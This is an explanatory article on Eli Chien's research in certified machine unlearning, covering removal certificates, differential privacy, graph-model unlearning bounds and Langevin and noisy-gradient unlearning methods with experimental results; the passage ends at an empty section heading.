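# Eli Chien's research on certified machine unlearning, from graphs to language models

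## Eli Chien's career and what a certified removal guarantee says

Eli Chien (簡翌, also I Chien) is a machine learning researcher who works on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of this work concerns certified unlearning, where a proof bounds the statistical difference between the changed model and one trained without that data. Chien earned a bachelor's degree at National Taiwan University (2012 to 2016) and a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2017 to 2022) under Olgica Milenkovic. The dissertation, *Learning on graphs* (2022), is about predicting the properties of nodes in networks, not unlearning, but Chien's first unlearning work came out the same year and deals with the same family of models. Chien was then a postdoctoral fellow with Pan Li at Georgia Tech (2023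 to 2025) and a visiting researcher at Google in 2025, and has been an assistant professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University since 2026.

Chien calls the field "Regulatable AI", a label that covers unlearning, privacy and AI copyright in National Taiwan University's *Profile of I Chien*. The motivation comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, often called the right to be forgotten, and from a similar California statute. In the abstract of a talk for Georgia Tech's *School of CSE Seminar Series*, Chien describes this right as covering the data "and the corresponding derivatives". On that reading, the right applies to the trained model as well as the database.

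### Why deleting the record is not enough

An administrator can erase a record from a database because it is stored in a known place, but nobody can look at a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and subtract one person's share. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the model fits the training data. A record moves the weights each time it comes up, and every later adjustment starts from weights that it helped to move. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training also draws the data in random batches, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights.

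The traces that data leaves behind in a system can be enough to expose someone. In 2015, Cao and Yang named the problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and collected examples from earlier research. One attack on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing used changes in the site's recommendations to infer six purchases per user with 90% accuracy for over a million users. Another combined a dosing model for the blood thinner warfarin with some demographic facts about a patient to recover the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

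### Exact unlearning

The obvious remedy is to retrain from scratch, training a new model on the remaining data. The field judges unlearning methods against this standard, but retraining is slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that Cao and Yang studied, needed over a day to retrain after one polluted sample was removed.

Their method rewrites the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. For instance, a simple spam filter may need only counts of how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. To forget a message, the operator subtracts its words from the counts and recomputes the filter. This gives the same result as retraining, and for Zozzle it took less than a second.

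Deep networks do not reduce efficiently to a few sums, so Bourtoule and colleagues changed how training uses the data. They split the data into disjoint shards, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote. Deleting a record then affects only one model. Within each shard, they added the data slice by slice and saved the weights before each new slice, so that retraining could resume from the weights saved just before the slice containing the deleted record.

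Splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each small model had too little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained network reduced that drop to about 2 points.

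Both methods are exact. By Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as training without the record. The definition compares distributions rather than individual models because training is random, so even retraining twice without the record would give two different models.

### The definition of certified removal

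Approximate unlearning requires a model to be close to one retrained without the deleted record, rather than identical to it. Having similar weights is not enough. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show why in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, using a linear model in which each record affects only one weight. That weight is non-zero if the record was in the training data and exactly zero if it wasn't. If a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the record was there.

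So they compare probabilities instead. Let $A$ be a randomised training algorithm, $D$ the dataset and $x$ the record to remove. The removal method $M$ receives the trained model, the dataset and the record, and produces a new model. Let $T$ be any set of possible models. Then $M$ performs $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every $D$, $x$ and $T$,

$$P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(A(D \setminus x) \in T) + \delta$$

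$$P(A(D \setminus x) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T) + \delta$$

Unlearning may produce any given kind of model at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as often as retraining does, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The same bound holds with unlearning and retraining exchanged. The first line prevents models that are rare after retraining from being common after unlearning, and the second prevents the reverse, so neither pattern can give away that unlearning was used. Retraining itself satisfies both lines with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$.

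If an outcome has a 1% probability under retraining and $\delta$ is practically zero, the two inequalities limit its probability after unlearning to the range in the table.

| $\epsilon$ | Factor $e^{\epsilon}$ | Lowest probability allowed | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.90% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.007% | practically no limit |

The value of $\epsilon$ limits how well a membership inference attack can work. Such an attack is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Let $T$ be the set of models on which the test answers yes, and suppose it wrongly answers yes for 1% of retrained models. At $\epsilon = 1$, it can answer yes for at most 2.7% of unlearned models, however it is designed. At $\epsilon = 5$, the guarantee would still hold if the test answered yes for about 99% of them.

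That is an upper bound on how well any attack can do, and real attacks may do much worse. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, cite evidence that models trained with formal privacy noise withstand popular attacks even when $\epsilon$ is around $10^8$. This protection may well be real, but at such values it is supported only by experiments with known attacks and not by the proof.

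The size of the allowance $\delta$ also matters. A method that fully retrains without the deleted data 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise returns the old model, meets the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$, even though it sometimes removes nothing. A useful certificate therefore needs a $\delta$ no larger than about one over the number of people in the data. In their experiments, Chien and colleagues set $\delta$ to $1/n$ for a dataset of $n$ records, which is about the largest defensible value.

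Even with a perfect score, deletion can leak information, because the definition compares one released model with one retrained model, and an attacker may also have seen the model from before the deletion. If a service publishes an exact total before and after Alice withdraws, the difference is Alice's entry. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletion can also expose other people's data. If a service publishes the median of an odd number of values and Alice, whose value lies above it, withdraws, the new median reveals someone else's value. The paper also constructs an artificial task that an algorithm can solve privately as long as nobody deletes anything. Once deletions begin, perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a handful of records reconstruct almost the whole dataset by withdrawing them one by one. Cohen and colleagues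 acknowledge that some existing unlearning algorithms are safe by their stricter standard, but their result applies to every definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including the one by Guo and colleagues.

### Differential privacy

The inequalities come from differential privacy, an older guarantee that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of a training procedure's outputs. Formally, $P(A(D) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(A(D') \in T) + \delta$ for every $T$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. This guarantee covers only training, with no removal method involved, and it holds before anyone asks for a deletion.

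Differential privacy is sufficient for unlearning. With $D' = D \setminus x$, it guarantees that the deployed model is statistically close to one retrained without $x$, so the removal method can leave the model unchanged. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that this also keeps an attacker from comparing the models before and after a deletion, because no second model is released. But the guarantee weakens as deletions add up. In the standard analysis, $\epsilon$ is ten times as large for ten records as for one.

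A model can allow certified removal without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training records and labels a new item by copying the label of the closest one. Its output depends directly on individual records, so it is not differentially private. But erasing a record takes almost no computation and leaves exactly the classifier that would have existed without it, so the removal guarantee holds with $\epsilon = 0$.

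Bourtoule and colleagues reject even the claim that differential privacy is sufficient for unlearning. They argue that a differentially private model keeps a small contribution from every record, while forgetting requires a contribution of zero. They are right under their definition, but the objection applies equally to any certified method with $\epsilon$ above zero, including Chien's. The two camps disagree about whether a bounded trace counts as forgetting, which is a question of definition that a mathematical bound on the trace's size can't settle.

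The stronger argument against relying on differential privacy is its price in accuracy. Training has to hide every possible record in every possible dataset, and it does so by adding noise. The usual recipe adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change the output. At $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ this comes to about 4.8 times $\Delta$. For differential privacy $\Delta$ has to be the worst case over all datasets. Take the median of 1,001 incomes between 0 and 1,000,000. If about half the incomes were 0 and the rest 1,000,000, one extra record could shift the median by 500,000, and the noise must cover that even if no real dataset looks so odd.

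Unlearning only has to hide which record was removed, not the remaining data, because the unlearned and retrained models share that data. Heinzler and colleagues prove that noise fitted to the remaining data is enough. If the incomes next to the median are 100 away from it, one extra record can move the median by at most 50, and the noise shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The researchers leave open how to compute the right noise level for larger problems without most of the computation that retraining requires.

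Guo and colleagues describe a spectrum from retraining, which keeps full accuracy but requires the most computation at each deletion, to differential privacy, which requires no computation at deletion but lowers accuracy from the start. Certified unlearning is meant to offer a better tradeoff between these extremes. In *Certified Graph Unlearning*, Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022) adopted both this spectrum and the definition, and observed that differentially private models for graph data needed a very large $\epsilon$ to reach acceptable accuracy, even when they had to protect only a single node or edge.

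### Convex and strongly convex losses

Whether anyone can prove such a certificate depends heavily on the shape of the loss. The loss is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights, the height is the loss, and training is a ball rolling downhill. If the loss is convex, the ball reaches the lowest level from any starting point, but that level may be flat, so the ball can stop in many places. A strongly convex loss is a bowl with a single lowest point and walls that curve upward at no less than some fixed rate $m$. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and the ball can stop in one that isn't the lowest.

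The formal condition for strong convexity is that, for any two settings $u$ and $v$ of the weights,

$$\langle u - v,\ \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v) \rangle \ge m \lVert u - v \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla f$ is the slope of the loss. Setting $m = 0$ gives plain convexity. Practitioners can turn a convex loss into a strongly convex one by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is routine in logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

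The bowl shape makes it possible to bound the effect of one record. Suppose the loss is an average over $n$ records and no record contributes a slope steeper than $G$. Swapping one record for another changes the slope at the old lowest point by at most $2G/n$. Because the walls curve upward at rate $m$ or more, the lowest point can move by at most $2G/(mn)$. With $G = 1$, $m = 0.01$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is 0.02. By the recipe above, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 on each weight hides a move of that size at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In a flat trough, the same small tilt could send the ball to the far end. In a mountain range, it could tip the ball into another valley, and no comparable bound exists.

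The early certificates, including the one Guo and colleagues proved for their removal method, a single corrective step on the weights, required a convex, or bowl-shaped, training objective. Chien and colleagues explain that the proofs track how far the best setting of the weights moves, and without convexity there may be no unique best setting. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still finds that most unlearning theory is limited to convex objectives and to models with few parameters relative to the data. In *Highlighted Publications*, Chien acknowledges that the assumptions behind certified methods do not hold for large language models.

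## 2022 to 2023: removing nodes, edges and features from graph models

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the users of a social network and their friendships, or scientific papers and the citations between them. Each node usually has features, such as the words in a paper. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts something about a node, such as a paper's subject, from its own features and those of the nodes around it. The removal method by Guo and colleagues does not cover such models, because it assumes that each record affects only its own term in the loss. Chien, Chao Pan and Olgica Milenkovic proved the first removal certificates for graph models in *Certified Graph Unlearning* (2022). The 2023 conference version is titled *Efficient Model Updates for Approximate Unlearning of Graph-Structured Data*.

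### Why one deletion changes many records

The proofs deal with simple graph convolution (SGC), a GNN without the usual nonlinear steps. SGC replaces each node's features with the average over the node and its neighbours, and repeats this $K$ times. It then fits a linear classifier to the averaged features $Z = P^K X$, where $X$ has one row of features per node and $P$ is the averaging matrix. The averaging has no weights to train. With logistic loss and a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the classifier's loss is strongly convex.

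Suppose three nodes are all joined to each other and have the values 3, 6 and 9. After one round of averaging, each node has the value 6. If the operator first sets the 3 to zero, each node ends up with 5 instead. The deletion changes all three nodes, whereas in a table without edges it would change only one row. In a large graph, a couple of rounds can spread the effect of one deletion to thousands of training nodes, each with its own term in the loss.

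Chien and colleagues define three kinds of removal request. A node feature request erases a node's features and label but keeps its edges, as when a user wipes a profile but stays on the platform. An edge request deletes only a connection between two nodes. A node request removes a node's features, label and all its edges, as when a user closes an account.

### One step towards the new optimum

Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, $D$ the original data and $D'$ the data after the deletion. The lowest point of the loss has moved, and the method estimates its new position with one step of Newton's method:

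$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \nabla L(w^*, D) - \nabla L(w^*, D')$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in slope that the deletion causes at the old weights, and $H$, the Hessian, measures the new loss's curvature in each direction. A larger $\Delta$ makes the step longer, and stronger curvature makes it shorter. If the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the step lands on the new lowest point and unlearning is exact. Logistic loss isn't quadratic, so the step lands only near that point.

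In the version by Guo and colleagues, $\Delta$ contains only the deleted record's contribution. The graph version adds the change in every other training node's term, and the proofs are mostly devoted to bounding that sum.

The slope of the new loss at $w^-$, which Chien and colleagues call the gradient residual, measures how far the step missed the minimum. Without noise, the slope at retrained weights would be zero, so anyone holding the remaining data could compute the slope and recognise an unlearned model by its nonzero value. Training therefore adds a random linear term $b^T w$ to the loss, where $b$ is a vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\alpha$.

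The tilt hides the residual because it moves the lowest point at random. If the step leaves a residual $u$, the unlearned weights are exactly those that retraining would have produced with the noise vector $b - u$ instead of $b$. When $u$ is short compared with $\alpha$, both vectors are almost equally likely draws. By a theorem of Guo and colleagues, the certificate holds if

$$\lVert u \rVert \le \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\log(1.5/\delta)}}$$

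The right-hand side is the privacy budget. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, it is about 0.023.

### The three bounds

For each kind of request, Chien and colleagues prove an upper limit on the residual. In the table, $m$ is the number of training nodes, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and $d$ is the degree of the deleted node, counting the node itself as a neighbour. The constants $c$ and $c_1$ limit how steep the loss can be, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ limit how fast its first and second derivatives can change. For logistic loss, $c = c_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1/4$. The last column uses these values with $\lambda = 0.01$, $m = 1001$, $K = 2$ and $d = 4$.

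| Request | Upper limit on the residual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Node feature | $\dfrac{\gamma_2\,(2c\lambda + (c\gamma_1 + \lambda c_1)\,d)^2}{\lambda^4 (m-1)}$ | 28,000 |
| Edge | $\dfrac{16\,\gamma_2 K^2 (c\gamma_1 + \lambda c_1)^2}{\lambda^4 m}$ | 108,000 |
| Whole node | $\dfrac{\gamma_2\,(2c\lambda + K(c\gamma_1 + \lambda c_1)(2d-1))^2}{\lambda^4 (m-1)}$ | 335,000 |

For features and whole nodes, the limit grows roughly with the square of the degree. A node with 99 neighbours raises the feature limit from 28,000 to about 17 million. In experiments that removed training nodes one at a time, deleting well-connected nodes also tended to use more of the budget.

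The number of averaging rounds, $K$, doesn't affect the feature limit. Each node's averaged features are a weighted mix of the original ones, and erasing one node's features changes the mix by at most that node's weight in it. More rounds spread the node's influence over more nodes, but its weights across the whole graph still add up to at most $d$. Deleting an edge or a node changes the averaging rule, so each round can add a new error and the limit depends on $K$.

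A limit of 28,000 is far too large for a budget of 0.023. The same assumptions limit the slope at the old weights to $2c + (c\gamma_1/\lambda + c_1)d = 106$, so judged by these limits, the Newton step looks worse than leaving the weights unchanged. With these constants, its limit drops below 106 only when there are more than about 265,000 training nodes. The limit is so large mainly because of the factor $1/\lambda^4$, which is 100 million here. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 would bring the feature limit down to 0.012, within the budget, but it would also confine the weights to a length of at most 1 and restrict what the classifier can learn.

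### Measuring the residual and spending the budget

In practice the method relies on a limit computed from the actual data:

$$\lVert \nabla L(w^-, D') \rVert \le \gamma_2\, \lVert Z' \rVert\, \lVert H^{-1}\Delta \rVert\, \lVert Z' H^{-1}\Delta \rVert$$

$Z'$ holds the averaged features after the deletion, $H^{-1}\Delta$ is the step the method took, and $Z'H^{-1}\Delta$ is the resulting change in the nodes' scores. The step's length enters the limit twice, so a short step gives a small limit. The worst-case formula instead uses the longest step that any dataset could require. Yi and Wei (2025), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, compared versions of both limits with the true residual on Cora, a network of scientific papers. The residual stayed within both limits, and the data-dependent one was tighter.

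Residuals add up over successive requests, so the operator keeps a running total of the computed limits. If the next request would take the total over the budget, the operator retrains the model from scratch with fresh noise and resets the total to zero. Adding more noise allows a larger budget and fewer retrainings but makes the classifier less accurate.

Chien and colleagues also describe a way to avoid retraining altogether. The operator sets the noise in advance from the worst-case formula and the expected number of requests, and refuses to delete hub nodes, which have very many neighbours. This fits badly with a right to erasure, because the most connected users couldn't use it. With the running total, hubs can be deleted, but their requests make the next retraining come sooner.

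### Experiments

The tests covered six graphs: the citation networks Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and two networks of products that Amazon customers bought together. They range from 2,708 nodes in Cora to 169,343 in ogbn-arxiv. The researchers compared their method with retraining SGC after every request and with two approaches that ignore the edges, retraining a classifier and the method of Guo and colleagues. By default, they used two averaging rounds, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$.

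Chien and colleagues report in the conference version that when they deleted 200 of the 1,208 training nodes on Cora, accuracy was 0.1% lower than with retraining and the process took a quarter of the time. Their 2022 abstract gives the same figures for 20% of the nodes. Accuracy was 12% higher than with unlearning methods that ignore the graph, for a similar running time. The simpler method of Guo and colleagues required less computation but was often slower, because it could use up its budget sooner and need more retraining.

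The certificate doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. On PubMed, accuracy sometimes rose as data was removed, and on the Amazon Photo network it was unstable. For both Amazon networks, the researchers set the noise to $\alpha = 10$, a hundred times the usual level.

Yi and Wei later reran the method on Cora with a slightly different averaging rule. Their results for deleting whole nodes are less favourable.

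| Nodes deleted | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 200 | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| 400 | 82.4% | 81.5% |
| 600 | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| 800 | 80.1% | 76.7% |

Unlearning was about twice as fast as retraining, taking 0.20 seconds per node compared with 0.44. The accuracy gap was half a point after 200 deletions and more than three points after 800. On ogbn-arxiv, the two methods were equally accurate after 100 deletions, but unlearning took only about 25% less time.

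Yi and Wei also checked whether the deleted data still influenced predictions. They gave 100 Cora nodes a special marker and a made-up label, then trained a model. It assigned all 100 nodes, and 52% of the whole graph, to the made-up class. After unlearning with Chien's method, none of the 100 nodes and 0.09% of the graph remained in that class. Retraining brought both figures to zero.

### Classifying whole graphs

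In *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (2022), Pan, Chien and Milenkovic studied the case where each training example is an entire graph, such as a molecule or a group within a social network. They replaced the averaging with a graph scattering transform, which passes the features through a series of fixed filters, takes absolute values between them and condenses each graph into a short list of numbers. Unlike SGC, this transform is nonlinear, because it takes absolute values. But its filters are set by formulas, not trained, so the only part that learns from the data is still a linear classifier with a strongly convex loss, and the Newton step and its certificate still apply.

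The transform processes each graph separately, so removing a user from one graph changes only the numbers for that graph. Across five datasets, the nonlinear operation raised accuracy by 3.5% on average.

The main experiment used 100 training graphs from IMDB, a film dataset, with removal requests affecting 90 of them. On average, the method was 10.38 times faster than retraining a standard GNN after every request, and 2.6% more accurate. The two models differ, so part of the gain comes from the scattering transform, which needs little computation or data, and not from unlearning.

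### Later work on the method's limits

The most serious restriction of Chien's method is that it covers only linear classifiers, while most GNNs in use train several nonlinear layers. *IDEA* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can be run on three popular nonlinear GNNs. It can also be used to delete only some of a node's features, for example a user's age but not their interests. IDEA works with ordinarily trained models and adds noise to the weights after the unlearning update, whereas Chien's method requires the operator to add noise to the loss during training, before anyone asks for a deletion.

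IDEA's proof still assumes a strongly convex loss, which multilayer networks don't have, so for those networks IDEA is a practical approximation without a valid certificate. Its accuracy also varied by network type. With 5% of Cora's training nodes deleted, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) matched that of retraining on one type (84.4 against 83.8) but was ten points lower on another (72.6 against 82.9).

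Dong and colleagues also attacked SGC models after unlearning to see whether they could recover edges deleted from Cora. The attack scored 66.5 against Chien's method and 50.1 against IDEA, where 50 is random guessing. The higher score doesn't prove that Chien's certificate failed, because papers that cite each other tend to be similar, and an attacker can sometimes guess a link that the model never saw. The attack scored 55.6 even against one variant of an exact method, which retrains part of the model without the deleted edges. The comparison doesn't include a score for full retraining.

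Chien's method also saves little time on very large graphs, because it repeats the averaging over the whole graph for each request and speeds up only the classifier update. Yi and Wei tested this on ogbn-papers100M, a citation network with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges, and unlearning saved about a minute out of nearly two hours. The averaging took over 6,000 seconds, while retraining the classifier took less than 80 and the Newton step less than 20.

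Yi and Wei's method, ScaleGUN, stores the intermediate results of the averaging and updates only the part of the graph near a deletion. It ignores changes below a chosen threshold, and they prove that the resulting error can be added to the residual and hidden by the same noise. Deleting 5,000 edges from the large network took 20 seconds, compared with 1.91 hours for retraining. The threshold has to be small because the error uses up the budget. On ogbn-arxiv, the largest threshold triggered retraining at each of 100 deletions, while one 100,000 times smaller triggered none. ScaleGUN's certificate is still limited to linear models.

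Unlearning can also affect people who never asked for a deletion. *GUIC* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with three similar loan applicants. A fairness rule in training keeps them at the same 7% interest rate. When one withdraws, two of the three links that kept their rates equal disappear, and the remaining applicants' rates change to 6% and 8%. GUIC replaces the deleted node with an artificial one to preserve the links, and corrects the weights so that similar people keep receiving similar predictions.

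On a dataset of US bail defendants, GUIC scored 71.7 for fairness, close to the 72.8 of a retrained model and above the 57.2 of Chien's method. Its accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 77.8% for Chien's method and 80.3% for retraining. Wang and colleagues report that it ran at least three times faster than retraining. But GUIC builds the artificial node from the deleted person's features, removing only the direction that most affected the loss and adding a little noise. An operator who stores that node therefore keeps a slightly altered copy of much of the data the person asked to have erased.

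## 2024 to 2025: noisy gradient descent as a method of unlearning

The graph certificates rely on a Newton step, which needs a strongly convex loss and a curvature calculation that takes a great deal of computation for large models. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Chien, Haoyu Wang and Pan Li of Georgia Tech and Ziang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented Langevin unlearning, which uses only the slope of the loss, a quantity that ordinary training already computes. The operator adds random noise to every training step and, after a deletion request, continues the same training on the updated data. The method is named after Langevin dynamics, a physical model of a particle that slides downhill while random collisions knock it about.

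### One distribution of models for each dataset

Let $x_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps and $f_D$ the average loss on dataset $D$. Each training step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_R\left(x_t - \eta \nabla f_D(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\, W_t\right)$$

Each step moves the weights down the gradient of $f_D$ with step size $\eta$ and adds fresh Gaussian noise $W_t$, whose strength depends on $\sigma$. If the weights leave a ball of radius $R$, the projection $\Pi_R$ returns them to the nearest point in the ball. To unlearn a record, the operator replaces it with any other record, producing a dataset $D'$ of the same size. The operator then runs $K$ more steps with $f_{D'}$ in place of $f_D$.

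The noise keeps the weights moving indefinitely, but the probability of finding them in any given region settles over time. Chien and colleagues prove that it settles to the same value from every starting point, so each dataset has exactly one stationary distribution of models. The influence of the starting point fades because noise can carry the weights from anywhere in the ball to anywhere else.

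This holds even if the loss isn't convex, so the method doesn't need a single best setting of the weights. Unlearning then means moving from the distribution for $D$ to the one for $D'$.

### Rényi difference

To measure how far apart two distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are, Chien and colleagues use the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\nu \,\|\, \nu') = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu'}\left[\left(\frac{\nu(x)}{\nu'(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

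The fraction compares how likely a model $x$ is under each distribution. The order $\alpha$, which must be above 1, sets how much weight large ratios get. The divergence can change when $\nu$ and $\nu'$ swap places, so the researchers take the larger of the two values and call it the Rényi difference. It is zero when the distributions are identical. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s$ and means a distance $z$ apart, it is $\alpha z^2/(2s^2)$.

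A Rényi difference of $r$ of order $\alpha$ implies an $(\epsilon, \delta)$ certificate with $\epsilon = r + \log(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the second term alone is 9.2, so a strict certificate needs a higher order. At $\alpha = 20$, the term falls to about 0.5.

### How further training reduces the privacy loss

Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the Rényi difference between the stationary distributions for $D$ and $D'$. This is the privacy loss that training leaves behind. After $K$ unlearning steps, the remaining loss satisfies

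$$\varepsilon_K \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_k\right)\varepsilon_0$$

where $R_k$ is the rate of improvement at step $k$. Suppose $\alpha = 2$, every $R_k$ is 0.01 and the initial loss is 10. Each step then reduces the loss by about half a percent, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 920 steps. At $\alpha = 20$, the same hundredfold reduction takes about 9,200.

For a strongly convex loss with curvature of at least $m$, the initial loss obeys

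$$\varepsilon_0 \le \frac{4\alpha S^2 M^2}{m\sigma^2 n^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of records removed at once, $M$ is the steepest slope that a single record can contribute and $n$ is the size of the dataset. The bound grows with the square of $S$, so removing 100 records instead of one makes it 10,000 times as large. The extra work is much smaller, because each step removes a fixed proportion of the loss. With $\alpha = 2$ and $R_k = 0.01$, the larger request needs about 1,840 additional steps.

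Unlearning usually needs fewer steps than retraining because it starts closer to the target. Its initial loss, $\varepsilon_0$, shrinks as the dataset size $n$ grows, while random starting weights get no closer to the target. But the number of steps saved grows only with the logarithm of $n$. More noise also reduces $\varepsilon_0$, but it makes the model less accurate.

### The bound for non-convex losses

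Chien and colleagues describe Langevin unlearning as the first approximate unlearning framework with a guarantee for non-convex problems. The rate in this case is

$$R_k = \ln\left(1 + \frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{(1+\eta L)^2\, C_k}\right)$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and $C_k$ is an upper limit on the log-Sobolev constant, which is large when noise takes a long time to spread the weights over the landscape. The proof caps $C_k$ at

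$$6\left(4(R+\eta M)^2 + 2\eta\sigma^2\right)\exp\left(\frac{4(R+\eta M)^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a projection radius of 1, a negligible $\eta M$ and $\eta\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the exponential is $e^{200}$ and the cap is about $10^{88}$. At the cap, a hundredfold reduction would take more than $10^{90}$ steps, so the guarantee is valid but unusable. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that when the operator needs a proof, the method is practical only for strongly convex losses.

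These formulas come from a corrected version dated September 2025. Ahmed Mehdi Inane had found two calculation errors in the appendix, and fixing them slightly changed the results for losses that are not strongly convex. The experiments were unaffected.

### Experiments with logistic regression

Because the non-convex bound was so loose, the researchers ran their tests on strongly convex logistic regression. One task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 training images from MNIST. The other was to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, using 50,000 training images and features from a fixed public image network.

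They compared their method with Descent-to-Delete, by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, in which the operator trains without noise and adds it only to the published weights. One Langevin step was enough to unlearn one record at every $\epsilon$ they tested between 0.1 and 5. Accuracy was similar to that of retraining, which took 10,000 steps. Descent-to-Delete was much less accurate after one step, even though the researchers let the operator keep a secret copy of the noiseless weights.

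The figure of 10,000 depends partly on the set-up. The researchers drew the starting weights from a distribution centred on 1,000, far from the solution, and fixed the number of training steps in advance. In a companion paper, they trained on the full data for only 1,000 steps in similar tasks, which is still far more than one step.

When removing 100 records at $\epsilon = 1$, Langevin unlearning took 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete in batches of 20, but could take more steps in batches of 5. This is because of how the proof handles successive requests. Rényi differences don't obey the ordinary triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is at most the length of a detour. They obey a weaker version, in which a bound at order $\alpha$ for one request requires a bound at order $2\alpha$ for the previous one. The order therefore grows 16-fold over the five requests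 needed with batches of 20, and more than 500,000-fold over the 20 requests needed with batches of 5.

The researchers also removed all 100 records at once. Even when the noise was so low that the initial guarantee was around $\epsilon = 100$, which is practically meaningless, further training brought it down to 1. The method needed at most about 2,500 steps at any noise level they tried.

### Mini-batches and repeated requests

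Langevin unlearning uses the whole dataset at every step, while practitioners usually train on small random batches. The same four researchers extended the method to mini-batches in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also presented at NeurIPS. They divide the data into fixed batches of size $b$ and go through them in the same order in every epoch (a full pass over the data).

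The new proof measures the distance between the models themselves and converts it into a Rényi difference only at the end. Imagine two training runs, one on $D$ and one on $D'$, with the same starting weights and the same noise. They differ only when they reach the batch with the changed record, which can push them apart by at most $2\eta M/b$. With a strongly convex loss, every step also multiplies the existing gap by at most $c = 1-\eta m$. After any amount of training, the gap is therefore at most

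$$Z = \frac{2\eta M}{b}\cdot\frac{1}{1-c^{\,n/b}}$$

With $\eta = M = 1$, $m = 0.01$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $b = 100$, this is about 0.03. One unlearning epoch on $D'$ shrinks the gap to about 0.012, and the noise hides the remaining difference. The privacy loss after $K$ epochs is at most $\alpha Z^2 c^{2Kn/b}/(2\eta\sigma^2)$.

Distances between models do obey the ordinary triangle inequality. When a new request arrives, the operator adds that request's gap of 0.03 to whatever remains of the gaps from earlier requests, without changing $\alpha$. In this example, with one epoch per request, the total never exceeds about 0.05, however many requests arrive.

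The researchers tested this by removing 100 records in sequence at $\epsilon = 1$ from two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With full batches, the method used about 10% of the gradient computations earlier methods needed. With batches of 128, it used about 2%, at similar accuracy. Full-batch training is identical to Langevin unlearning, so the full-batch saving comes entirely from the better proof. For a single deletion, however, the Langevin proof gave a tighter bound than the new proof did with full batches. Very small batches can make the model unstable and less accurate.

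The proof still requires a convex loss, because without convexity a step can push the two runs further apart. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the gap no longer shrinks by a fixed proportion, so the privacy loss falls only in proportion to $1/K$. The initial gap can also grow with every training epoch. With a ball of diameter 10, $b = 128$ and $\eta = M = 1$, the proven advantage over retraining disappears after 640 training epochs.

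### Privacy loss that stops growing

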